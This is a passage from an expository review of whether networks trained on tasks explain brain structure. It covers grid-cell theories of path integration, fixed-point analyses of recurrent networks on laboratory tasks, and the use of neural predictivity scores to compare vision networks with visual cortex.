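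To get hexagons from efficient coding, theorists have to make the code favour certain spatial frequencies. The centre-surround target does this, as the Fourier theory showed. A metric loss (also called a conformal loss) does it too. This loss penalises the code when the distance between g(x) and g(x′) is not proportional to the distance on the floor, but only for positions within some range σ of each other. Dorrell and Whittington show that it also favours a ring of frequencies. Waves much longer than σ barely change within that range, while very short waves make neighbouring positions look as different as distant ones. The researcher again chooses the grid spacing, this time by setting σ in the loss instead of the width of a place field.

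Both methods produce hexagons whose axes fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which experimenters have not observed in animals. This misalignment helps encode position. If all the cells in a module share a lattice, each cell responds the same way at two positions one lattice step apart, so the module's activity alone can't distinguish them. If the lattices are rotated relative to each other, some cells respond differently at positions where others respond the same. The alignment of real grid cells is therefore a flaw in a code that only represents position, and Dorrell and Whittington take it as a sign that the code must also do something else.

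### Adding path integration

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned path integration into an equation:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every x

Here Δx is a step and W(Δx) is a table of weights that updates the activity. The weights may depend on the step but not on where the animal starts. Each cell's map must therefore be a constant plus a sum of waves. A population of N cells is also limited to fewer than N/2 frequencies, because each frequency requires both a sine and a cosine.

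The simpler case of an animal at angle θ on a circular track helps show why this leads to lattices. Each cell's activity is a constant plus waves in θ. In this example, the loss is lowest when the average squared distance between the activity patterns at different positions is largest, and only the waves contribute to this distance. Each cell's total squared activity over the track is limited, so a larger constant leaves less for the waves. Some constant is still necessary because the waves dip below zero and activity can't be negative.

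A single wave, cos θ, reaches −1, so it needs a constant of 1 to stay nonnegative, and that constant uses two thirds of the budget. Adding a second wave with half the height and twice the frequency gives cos θ + ½ cos 2θ, which never falls below −0.75, so the constant uses only about 47 percent. Adding waves at further multiples of the same frequency reduces this share more, and the map becomes a row of narrow, evenly spaced peaks. In two dimensions, the same reasoning gives a lattice.

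One such map already uses many frequencies, and the whole population can use only a limited number. Shifted copies of a map all contain the same frequencies, so a population made up of them stays within the limit. These copies form a module in which all the cells' grid axes are aligned.

The argument so far allows any lattice at any spacing. Dorrell and colleagues get hexagons by giving more weight to some pairs of positions than to others. Distant positions should look different but very close ones need not, which favours long waves. The animal visits only a limited area, and waves much longer than this area hardly vary within it, which favours short ones. The preferred frequencies therefore lie in a ring-shaped band, and a hexagonal lattice fits more frequencies into the band than any other lattice. (These steps are partly heuristic, and Dorrell and colleagues check them by optimising the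 code numerically.)

### Why one module is not enough

A loss based on squared distance gives only one module, because it gives the largest reward for separating patterns that are already far apart. Increasing the distance between two patterns from 3 to 4 units raises the squared distance by 7, while going from 0.5 to 1.5 raises it by only 2. But an animal gains little from further separating the patterns for two places it could already tell apart.

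Dorrell and colleagues therefore use a loss that levels off. For each pair of positions, the network pays a penalty of

exp( −‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ² )

multiplied by a weight for how much the pair matters. In this formula σ is a distance between activity patterns, roughly the smallest difference that other brain areas can detect. Measured in units of σ, going from 3 to 4 lowers the penalty by 0.01, and going from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers it by 0.56. The second improvement is now worth about fifty times as much as the first.

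A single module confuses positions one lattice step apart, so the new loss favours adding a second module with a different spacing. How far apart two positions must be before both modules confuse them depends on the ratio of the spacings. Along a straight line, modules with spacings of 40 and 60 cm both return to their starting pattern after 120 cm, while with spacings of 40 and 56 cm this takes 280 cm. The population as a whole therefore does better with frequencies that are not simply related, but each cell needs waves whose frequencies are simple multiples of one another to keep its activity above zero. Separate modules allow the frequencies to be simply related within each module without being simply related across modules.

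Dorrell and Whittington call the squared-distance kind of loss linear, because with total activity fixed it is a linear function of how much two patterns overlap, and the kind that levels off nonlinear. They computed the best code for each combination of choices, always with nonnegative activity and a fixed total:

| Number of neurons | Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|---|
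| More than the positions to distinguish | Linear or nonlinear | Place cells | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Few | Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells, each aligned |

With enough neurons, an animal that path-integrates should have place cells and no grid cells. So path integration leads to grid cells only when neurons are scarce, and to several modules only when the loss also levels off. The effect of path integration is clearest in the bottom row, where it turns scattered fields into aligned modules.

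Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reproduced the bottom-right result in trained networks in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*. Their self-supervised loss compares the network's own activity patterns with one another, so it needs no simulated place cells as targets. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the method combines ReLUs, a fixed total activity, recurrent weights that depend on the animal's step, and loss terms that separate distinct positions, preserve local distances and limit the network's capacity. The trained networks developed several modules with aligned axes. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories in which several modules are the best solution, this one and their own, and both use the loss that levels off. In other models with several modules, the designers had divided the cells into modules beforehand.

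This is better evidence for the path-integration account than the earlier networks gave, and it comes from the group that criticised them. But it doesn't show that the task alone is enough to produce grid cells. The distance-preserving term can favour a band of frequencies, much as the centre-surround target did, and most of the other ingredients are also design choices.

### The torus and the hexagon

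Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, ask which features of the code follow from path integration alone. When an animal walks one full lattice step, a module's activity returns to its starting pattern. This happens in two independent directions, so the module's activity patterns together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Recordings from grid modules show this shape.

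Xu and colleagues derive the torus from the task. An animal's steps add up to the same displacement in any order, so the updates to the activity must give the same result in any order. Firing rates are bounded, so the activity can't move ever farther from where it started. A theorem about continuous groups shows that the only connected structures that meet both conditions are circles, tori and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For two-dimensional space, the structure is a torus.

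Hexagonal firing doesn't follow in the same way. Xu and colleagues built a small network that forces the activity of 32 output units onto a torus and trained it with a metric loss. Hexagonal maps appeared when the torus was of intermediate size, while small tori gave diffuse maps and large ones gave maps closer to squares. They leave open why the brain produces hexagonal maps.

Xu and colleagues' derivation of the torus depends on a strict version of the task, in which a given step has the same effect everywhere and the map has no edges. An animal in a walled room could also track its position on a flat map that stops at the walls, as a plain place code does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to an ideal code without boundaries, not to the room itself.

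### Do the networks integrate with their grid cells?

A network may develop grid cells without using them to path-integrate. Researchers test whether it uses them by removing units or cutting connections and measuring how the network's performance changes.

In 2023, Schøyen and colleagues studied networks trained on centre-surround place cells. The networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the team also found band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, and these seemed to do the integrating.

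In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the units of a trained network by their firing maps and pruned the connections between the groups. The band cells received velocity information first. Band and grid cells together computed position, and the grid cells passed it to the output. The researchers then built such a circuit by hand, with band cells arranged in one-dimensional attractors that feed the grid cells.

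Band cells can integrate movement into a position because a position on a flat floor is just two numbers. One ring of cells can track movement along one direction, and a second ring can track it along another. A cell on such a ring fires at regular intervals along its own direction and doesn't respond to sideways movement, so its map consists of stripes. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the grid cells then form from the band cells because the training target favours grids, which would make the grids largely a product of the required answer format. In Chu and colleagues' account, the grid cells have a larger role because they take part in the integration.

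In a third experiment, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Not so griddy*, trained five networks to track one animal and removed the units with the highest grid scores. The error rose significantly more than when they removed the same number of units at random. Removing the units with the highest band scores or border scores (for firing along the walls) had a similar effect. This is hard to reconcile with networks that work without grid cells. The grid cells may deliver the position to the output, in which case removing them would increase the error even if the integration takes place elsewhere. The units with the highest band scores in these networks also had some grid structure, so removing one type partly removed the other. Because we can't tell from the output error where the integration happens, pruning connections between groups is more informative.

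In the continuous attractor model of the brain's grid cells, these cells carry a bump of activity and conjunctive cells move it. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that works this way. Networks whose weights depend on the step cannot have conjunctive cells, because they do not receive velocity as the activity of a unit. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard task-trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. If they are right, the networks match the brain in behaviour and in part of their representation, but not in their algorithm.

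### Tracking two animals at once

Redman and colleagues also changed the task, giving networks the speeds and directions of two animals moving around the same room. The target at each moment was the sum of the place-cell activity for the two positions, with the usual centre-surround fields. They reduced the penalty on large weights because they expected the harder task to need more of the network's capacity. The networks learned the task reasonably well, with a typical error of less than 10 cm on nearly half of the test paths.

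Networks trained on one animal failed at tracking two. Their error was about one metre, almost ten times that of networks trained on two animals. Further training helped, but only if the recurrent weights could change. The networks trained on two animals could also track a single one, with an error below 10 cm.

The two-animal networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than the one-animal networks. Many of the units with the best grid scores had honeycomb-like maps instead of separate peaks. The networks' activity also lacked the clear signs of a torus found in the one-animal networks. Some units responded to the position of one animal relative to the other, and removing them did more damage than removing grid, border or band units.

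Redman and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the differences between one-animal and two-animal networks. One-animal networks of half the size did not look like two-animal networks, so having fewer units per animal does not fully explain the differences. The main differences in grid and border scores remained when the stronger weight penalty was restored. The place fields had the same shape for one animal as for two, so the change in the task did affect the representation. However, the summed target also omits which animal is which, and a target with separate place cells for each animal might have given a different result.

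This matters for the path-integration account because animals also keep track of other animals. Redman and colleagues predict weaker grids and stronger border responses in an animal following a companion. They cite a brain-imaging study in which people with weaker grid-like signals did better at a task of this kind. Even if grid cells are the best code for tracking one position, they may not be the best for everything the entorhinal cortex has to track.

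### The eLife reviews

eLife published Dorrell and Whittington's article with comments from three reviewers. One of them objects to how the field uses normative models, which explain a brain structure as the best solution to some problem. The reviewer argues that researchers who know either the biological constraints or the function of grid cells can use such a model to find the other. Researchers who train networks have often tried to find both at once. They could then adjust the parameters until grid cells appeared, and other functions with other parameters might have produced grid cells too.

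Dorrell and Whittington reject the distinction. They reply that a theory is the whole procedure that leads to its predictions, and that nearly every theory has parameters or assumptions that serve the same purpose. They accept models that work only for certain parameter values, as long as researchers sweep the parameters and state how the results limit the claim.

That is a fair defence of models with narrow settings, but it doesn't address the point about inference. Anyone who tunes the parameters to make path integration produce grid cells should make the same effort for rival functions. Dorrell and Whittington come closest to this when they compare optimal codes with and without path integration, keeping everything else the same, though their comparison covers only the rivals they included.

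At least one other set of constraints may produce grid cells. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* trained a network to predict the next sensory observation from earlier, partly masked ones, and the network developed both grid-like and place-like units. The grid-like units appeared even when the researchers removed all information about the animal's movement, although the network could still infer movement from the changing observations. The network had only one module. The grid-like units also depended on Dale's law, the biological rule that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets. Without this rule, their number fell from 58 to 3, though a single comparison may exaggerate the effect because the count varies so much between seeds. When the researchers let the network learn a constant input for each unit, no unit met the criterion for a grid cell.

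The reviewers' other main complaint is that Dorrell and Whittington overstated the experimental evidence, calling the evidence from behaviour "specific and strong". Their best example is a study by Gil and colleagues, who removed a type of glutamate receptor from areas near the hippocampus in mice. This disrupted the grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and made the mice worse at path integration. One reviewer replies that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the result has other interpretations. The reviewer also notes that grid patterns become irregular in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals still path-integrate to some extent. Another reviewer points out that grid cells might show the result of path integration without performing it, which is close to what the lesion studies suggest for trained networks.

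Cells within a module are also less perfectly aligned than the theory assumes. Recordings show small but consistent differences in their orientation and spacing, and each cell fires more strongly at some points of its lattice than at others. Dorrell and Whittington answer that the path-integrating networks of Sorscher and colleagues show a similar spread of angles, while the models without path integration give 30-degree offsets that nobody has found in animals. They admit that the differences in firing strength have no obvious role in their account.

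They accept the general criticism of the experimental evidence and promise to tone down their claims. They still think three lines of evidence link grid cells to path integration: the impaired navigation when grid cells fail, the normative models, and the match between attractor models and measured connections. Since the reviewers dispute what the normative models can show, the case rests mainly on the other two, and neither comes from training networks on a task.

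## Recurrent networks trained on the same laboratory tasks

The grid-cell studies looked for a structure that researchers already knew from the brain. Other researchers have trained thousands of recurrent networks on simple laboratory tasks and measured how similar the networks are to one another. Four tasks come up repeatedly:

- In the flip-flop task, a network has three input channels that carry zeros and an occasional pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must show the last pulse on the matching channel, so the network has to remember three bits.
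- In sine wave generation, a constant input specifies a frequency, and the network must produce a wave of that frequency.
- In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses of different heights with a pause between them, and must report which was higher.
- In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue. It must keep a running total of the signal that the cue selects and ignore the other.

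### Fixed points

A recurrent network updates its state h(t) from its previous state and the current input x(t) by a rule h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). A fixed point is a state h* that this rule leaves unchanged for some constant input x, usually zero, so that h* = F(h*, x). Once the network reaches a fixed point, it stays there until the input changes.

A network with a single unit can illustrate this. Let the rule be

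h(t) = tanh( 2h(t−1) + 3x(t) )

Without input, this network has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. At each step, a small disturbance near −0.96 or 0.96 shrinks to about a sixth of its size, so these two points are stable. A small disturbance near 0 doubles, so that point is unstable. If the unit is at 0.96 and a pulse of −1 arrives, its activity jumps to −0.80, moves to −0.92 and settles at −0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last pulse.

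Three such units side by side solve the flip-flop task. Together they have 27 fixed points. The eight stable ones lie at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three bits. The others lie at the middles of the edges, the middles of the faces and the centre, and are unstable in one, two and three directions respectively. They mark the borders between memories, where a small push determines which corner the network ends up in. A map of the fixed points and the routes between them thus summarises the algorithm by showing the possible memories and how the network can move from one to another.

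In a large network, researchers have to find the fixed points numerically. They define a quantity such as

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the activity changes slowly, and a program searches for states that minimise it. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), the search starts many times from states that the network visits while doing its task. Researchers usually include slow points, where the activity still drifts, but too slowly to matter during a trial.

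Around each fixed point, they then approximate the network by a linear rule:

h(t) − h* ≈ J ( h(t−1) − h* )

The table J records how strongly each unit's next activity responds to a small change in every unit's current activity. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which displacements in certain directions grow or shrink at each step. A factor of size less than 1 means a displacement dies away, and a factor of 1 means it persists. A row of fixed points along which displacements persist is a line attractor, which can store a quantity such as a running total. Complex eigenvalues mean the activity rotates. Some networks also have limit cycles, which are closed loops of states that the activity goes around repeatedly.

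### Comparing four architectures

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained networks on flip-flop memory, sine wave generation and context-dependent integration. They compared plain recurrent networks with three gated designs (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), in which extra units control how much of the old state the network keeps. For each task, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 seeds for every combination of the four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

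To compare the geometry of the networks' activity, they used a measure called SVCCA. It takes the main directions of activity in two networks that receive the same inputs, and finds the linear combinations of those directions that correlate most strongly between the networks. On all three tasks, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. But the measure could be misleading about what networks compute. In one example from the integration task, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network.

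The fixed points agreed much better. For each flip-flop network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the activity 100 times close to each fixed point, recorded where it went, and made a graph of the probabilities of moving between fixed points. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, with eight stable points and unstable points that route the activity between the stable ones. In the sine task, each input frequency had one fixed point, and the activity looped around it at roughly the right frequency. In the integration task, all the designs approximated a line attractor.

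The arrangement of points along the line attractor still varied with the activation function, and gated networks used many directions to keep a running total, while plain networks used one. The method works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded any network that did not have the most common number. That removed the networks most likely to have found another solution, but they made up less than 10 percent of the population.

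Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the arrangement of fixed points "often appears universal across all architectures". *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) later summarised the result less carefully as "networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions", omitting the "often" and not limiting the claim to the tasks tested.

### Two solutions that differ after the trial ends

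Networks solve delayed discrimination, which was not one of those tasks, in at least two ways. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 plain networks on it. Some stored each height of the first pulse as a different slow point, and others stored each height as a different limit cycle. Both kinds did well on the training range, even though the second pulse could arrive at any stage of a limit cycle. With longer delays and higher pulses, the output of a limit-cycle network began to oscillate.

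Turner, Dabholkar and Barak call their results "superficially opposite" to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They think the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and their use of inputs outside the training range. Two of their tasks involve measuring time intervals, which depends on activity that keeps changing, so a map of fixed points alone would miss much of the solution.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, investigated what determines whether a network learns slow points or a limit cycle. In their simplest task, a network starts in a given state and must output 0 during a delay, then 1 for a short response period. The network's activity can creep past a group of slow points, reach the response region at the right time, and then settle. Alternatively, it can keep going around a loop that passes through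 the response region.

Both solutions give the same output during the trial. Afterwards, the slow-point network's activity stays where it is, while the limit-cycle network's activity goes around the cycle again and repeats the response. An experimenter who stops recording at the end of the trial would miss this difference.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight correction in training, strongly influenced which solution appeared. High rates favoured limit cycles, while low rates allowed slow points. In one run, a network first learned slow points and later replaced them with a limit cycle.

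Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two small mathematical models. In each, training fails above a maximum learning rate, which falls as the delay T gets longer, roughly as T⁻⁴ to T⁻⁵ for slow points and T⁻² to T⁻³ for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore divides the maximum rate by about 16 to 32 for slow points, but only by about 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At a given learning rate, training can find a limit cycle but not slow points for a range of delays.

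They then trained more than 35,000 networks to remember which of two cues they had received. Longer delays again favoured limit cycles. Slow points still appeared at short delays, but not when the task required the output to return to zero for a short time after the response. The effect of this waiting period shows that a small change in a task, which might seem a minor detail in an animal experiment, can change the solution.

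### What makes networks more alike

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks, 50 in each of 68 conditions. The tasks were flip-flop memory, sine wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration. They compared the networks at three levels.

For behaviour, they measured how much errors varied between networks on trials or delays twice as long as those in training. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next pattern of activity from recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they matched up the units of two networks as well as possible and measured the remaining differences between their recurrent connections.

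| What increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal features. A network with little feature learning relies mostly on its random initial features, which differ from seed to seed. Harder tasks led to more feature learning, so Huang and colleagues isolated its effect by keeping the task fixed and scaling the networks' outputs and learning rates. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, just as harder tasks had. But it made their behaviour on longer trials less alike, perhaps because the networks fitted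 the training trials too closely. Feature learning may therefore explain part of the effect of task complexity, but not all of it.

The effect of network size also depends on feature learning. Larger networks tend to do less of it, so the researchers adjusted the training to hold it roughly constant. Without this adjustment, feature learning collapsed in the wider networks trained on the flip-flop task, and their dynamics became less alike rather than more. The regularisation result applies both to the penalty that favours sparse connections and to one that limits the number of independent patterns in the weights.

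Behaviour on longer trials therefore supports the contravariance principle, as the dynamics do, but the results don't clearly support it for representation. Huang and colleagues used SVCCA, which ignores how one state leads to the next, to compare the networks' activity, and found that similarity did not consistently follow task complexity. They argue that dynamics is the level to compare because recurrent networks compute through changes over time. But the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi also start from linear similarity between activity patterns, though they compare layers and not recurrent networks.

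The evidence on dynamics also has a weakness. As a null baseline, the researchers split the activity of a single network into two halves and measured the distance between them. These distances were on average about a tenth of those between different networks, so the differences between networks are real. But the baseline itself fell by roughly a quarter to a half from the easiest to the hardest versions of the tasks. The measure may give lower values on harder tasks, in which case some of the apparent convergence is an artefact.

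Extra outputs could have a similar effect. A network's activity must contain the information for its outputs, so two networks that give the same answers must share that information. Adding channels to a task increases the information they share, even if the networks do everything else differently. An average distance also can't show whether the networks vary smoothly or fall into separate types, such as those that use slow points and those that use limit cycles.

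### Whether the task or the training selects fixed points

The flip-flop task is the clearest case of convergence in this literature. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, because the task has eight combinations of outputs and a network needs at least one state for each. But the network's activity can keep changing while it stores a memory, as long as the outputs stay the same.

*KPFlow* (2025) uses "dynamic collapse" to describe the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method, to produce simple solutions made of fixed points and similar structures. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, 40 ordinary networks with different seeds and scales of starting weights all learned line attractors for context-dependent integration. On the flip-flop task, the first network trained with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one had no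 stable fixed points for any of the eight memories. Its outputs were slightly less accurate, and the penalised networks usually did worse than ordinary ones under the training conditions, which gives some reason to prefer the usual solution.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, found alternative solutions without starting a new training run. They took five trained flip-flop networks and changed the weights in small steps, always in directions that barely affect the outputs, and corrected any error that built up. Along the way, a continuous surface with eight regions, one for each memory, replaced the eight fixed points. The activity kept drifting within a region, mostly in directions that don't change the outputs, and the outputs stayed correct more than 99.9 percent of the time.

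The researchers also steered some networks to become as different from the original as possible. One of these recovered less well after its activity was disturbed, and another gradually lost its memories during long periods without input. A task with longer delays and more disturbances would rule out both, which fits the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. Ordinary training never produced these two networks, although the original task did not rule them out.

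One reason may be that training favours small weights. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a linear network that receives a number z and must output it after a delay τ. The output at other times doesn't matter. They compared solutions by the sum of the squared weights and by the total squared activity over time.

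If only the weights count and the delay is not very short, the best network holds the number in a single pattern of activity that hardly decays. If only activity counts, a nearly optimal network works like a relay. Each unit passes the signal to the next and amplifies it, so the activity stays very low until just before the answer is due. The relay is more sensitive to noise, because each stage also amplifies any disturbance. Qian and Pehlevan prove that

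(total activity) × (sensitivity to noise) ≥ τ²

so a network that reduces its activity far enough must become more sensitive to noise. They also show that gradient descent from small starting weights leads to a solution close to the one with the smallest weights, even without an explicit penalty.

The same trade-off appeared in tanh networks that had to remember one of two values. With a strong enough penalty on weights, they stored the value in stable fixed points. When the penalty on activity was strong enough relative to the penalty on weights, these fixed points disappeared, and the networks performed the same task with a precisely timed sequence of activity instead.

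Brains also have to limit their energy use and cope with noise, but they may balance these demands differently from ordinary training. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one signal from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task, and varied the noise and the penalties on activity and weights. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity best matched other properties of the recordings. Ordinary training tends to produce networks that mainly minimise their weights, and these matched less well.

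## Visual cortex: why very different networks predict it equally well

Recognising objects in photographs is much harder than remembering three bits, so by the contravariance principle it should be a better task for finding agreement between networks and brains.

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT (inferior temporal cortex). Cells in V1 respond mainly to edges. A linear classifier can identify an object's category from the activity of cells in IT, even when the object moves, turns or changes size. By the early 2010s, neuroscientists had good models of V1, but their models of V4 and IT poorly predicted how cells respond to new pictures.

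In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) searched for networks that are good at recognising objects. These networks predicted the responses of cells in IT far better than earlier models had, even though their internals were never adjusted to fit brain data. Yamins and colleagues took this as a sign that selection for good performance had directly shaped the cortex. This is a reverse inference, because it uses a network's resemblance to a brain area to infer what the area is for.

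### How to score a network against a brain

Yamins and colleagues made 5,760 pictures of computer-generated objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats. They pasted each object onto an unrelated natural background and varied its position, size and angle. Two macaques saw each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. A site's response to a picture was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

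The network then receives the same pictures, and the researchers record the activity of all the units in one layer. For each recording site, they use linear regression to find weights w₁, w₂ and so on for which the sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

comes as close as possible to the site's response, where x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the layer's n units. The network therefore doesn't need a unit that behaves like the cell, as long as some mixture of its units does. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and keep the one that predicts a brain area best.

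With thousands of units and a few thousand pictures, a regression can reproduce almost any responses it was fitted to. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. Many also use partial least squares, a form of regression that first compresses the units into typically 25 combinations that vary together with the cells' responses.

The last step corrects for noise. A cell responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. Researchers estimate the best possible score, the noise ceiling, from how well the responses on half of the trials match those on the other half. One common formula for the final score is

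(r / r_ceiling)²

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. If r is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the model explains about 56 percent of the variance that any model could explain. The score for a brain area is the median over its sites. This is neural predictivity.

### The original result

Yamins and colleagues first compared thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the picture. Each network's design had 57 parameters, including the number of layers and the size of the filters, and its filter weights were random. Among 2,016 randomly chosen designs, recognition performance correlated with IT predictivity at 0.55. The correlation was 0.78 among 2,043 designs from a search that optimised the design parameters, but not the individual weights, for recognition. The best of these designs predicted IT as well as the best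 designs from a search that optimised IT predictivity directly.

They then built a larger, four-layer network, using different objects and backgrounds from those in the test. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it was the best match for V4, explaining 51.7 percent, although they had selected that layer only for its usefulness to the top one.

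Recognition performance alone doesn't produce such scores. Yamins and colleagues tested this with an imaginary model that knows the category of every object and nothing else. Although this model recognises objects perfectly, it predicted IT significantly less well than the network did and explained practically nothing in V4. They concluded that a good fit requires both recognition performance and a hierarchical architecture. So even in the original paper, the task explains the cortex only within a certain class of networks.

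Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, turned the procedure into a public benchmark, Brain-Score. In its 2019 form it averaged four scores:

- neural predictivity for V4
- neural predictivity for IT
- how well the network's pattern of mistakes, picture by picture, matches that of people
- how well the network predicts the time at which the object's category becomes readable from activity in IT.

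The top model at the time was CORnet-S, which Kubilius and colleagues had designed with four areas, three of which had internal recurrent connections. They compared variants of the model and reported that recurrence was the main factor behind a high Brain-Score.

### Similar scores for different networks

Leaderboards rank networks even when their scores are nearly equal. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared the scores of trained networks with very different designs. The standard deviation across networks was 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. V1 was an exception, because a family of networks with known properties of V1 built in did clearly better than the others.

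Conwell and colleagues compared networks while changing one factor at a time. In *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), they found that architecture had very little effect on how well a network predicted human brain activity, even when the network had no convolution. The training task had clear effects, with relatively good results from networks trained to categorise and from self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by matching two crops of the same photograph. In a later study of 224 models, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues found that the training pictures mattered more than either architecture or training task. Many of the models predicted the brain about equally well although their internal representations clearly differed,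 and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

These comparisons help to fill the gap in Cao and Yamins's case for reverse inference, which lacked controls with capable networks trained for other purposes. Several such networks do about as well:

- Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, trained each stage of a network separately on artificial videos, without labels and without sending error signals between stages. It predicted V1, V2 and V4 in macaques better than a network of the same design trained on object recognition.
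- *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks trained only to reproduce fMRI responses, with no visual task. They rivalled the best task-trained networks in several areas of human visual cortex.
- Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, found that pure language models, which process text and not pictures, can predict responses in the visual cortex of macaques as well as humans. Macaques have no language, so the match can't mean that language shaped their visual cortex.

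Some networks do predict visual cortex better than others, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), a trained network predicted human brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places much better than the same network with random weights, and training on varied pictures worked better than training on faces alone. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared one architecture trained on many different tasks and found that V4 is specialised towards tasks that involve the meaning of a scene. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), shallow, self-supervised networks with low-resolution input reached 90 percent of a ceiling set by how consistent the responses are from one mouse to another. A deep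 network trained to recognise objects in sharper pictures, which researchers had often used as a model of the primate brain, reached 56 percent.

So researchers can use neural predictivity to detect a network that has the wrong kind of input, was trained on the wrong pictures, or wasn't trained at all. It is much less useful for choosing among capable networks trained on varied natural pictures, which are the ones researchers mostly want to compare.

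### Can the method recognise a network it already knows?

Networks may score almost equally because they are equally good models of the cortex, or because the method cannot tell them apart. To distinguish between these explanations, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They treated a sample of 3,000 units from each of its layers as the recorded cells and checked which of six candidate networks predicted those units best.

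One candidate always had the same design and training pictures as the hidden network, but usually started from a different random seed. The others included convolutional networks, the recurrent CORnet-S, and a transformer, which uses attention to combine information across the picture. The "recordings" contained no noise, which favored the method.

For most layers, the regression did pick the right design. For several layers of three of the networks, it picked a wrong one. In one case the hidden network was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, and the best match for some of its layers was CORnet-S. Anyone who relied on the score would have concluded that the hidden network was recurrent. This is awkward for the argument that CORnet-S's high Brain-Score reveals something about recurrence in the brain. (There is independent evidence for recurrence in the ventral stream, so the conclusion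 may still be right.)

Real brain recordings are noisy, and no candidate network has the same design as the brain. Regression sometimes identifies the wrong network even under ideal conditions, so it can't show which of two networks is more like the brain when their scores differ by a hundredth of a point. Still, it usually identifies the right one among six candidates, so its scores do reflect something about how a network works. How much they reflect also depends on the pictures, since Han and colleagues found that some types of stimuli separated the candidates better than others.

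### Better recognition, worse prediction

If recognition explains IT, then networks that recognise objects better should also predict IT better. This was roughly true of the networks available in the 2010s. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it still held for newer networks, measuring recognition by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In three sets of recordings from the Brain-Score website, the networks' fit to IT fell as their accuracy rose.

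The same trade-off appeared when 135 networks were tested on a fourth set of recordings. One network with 84.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the cells' responses no better than another with 74.3 percent. The trade-off remained with self-supervised training, with transformers, and with larger sets of training images.

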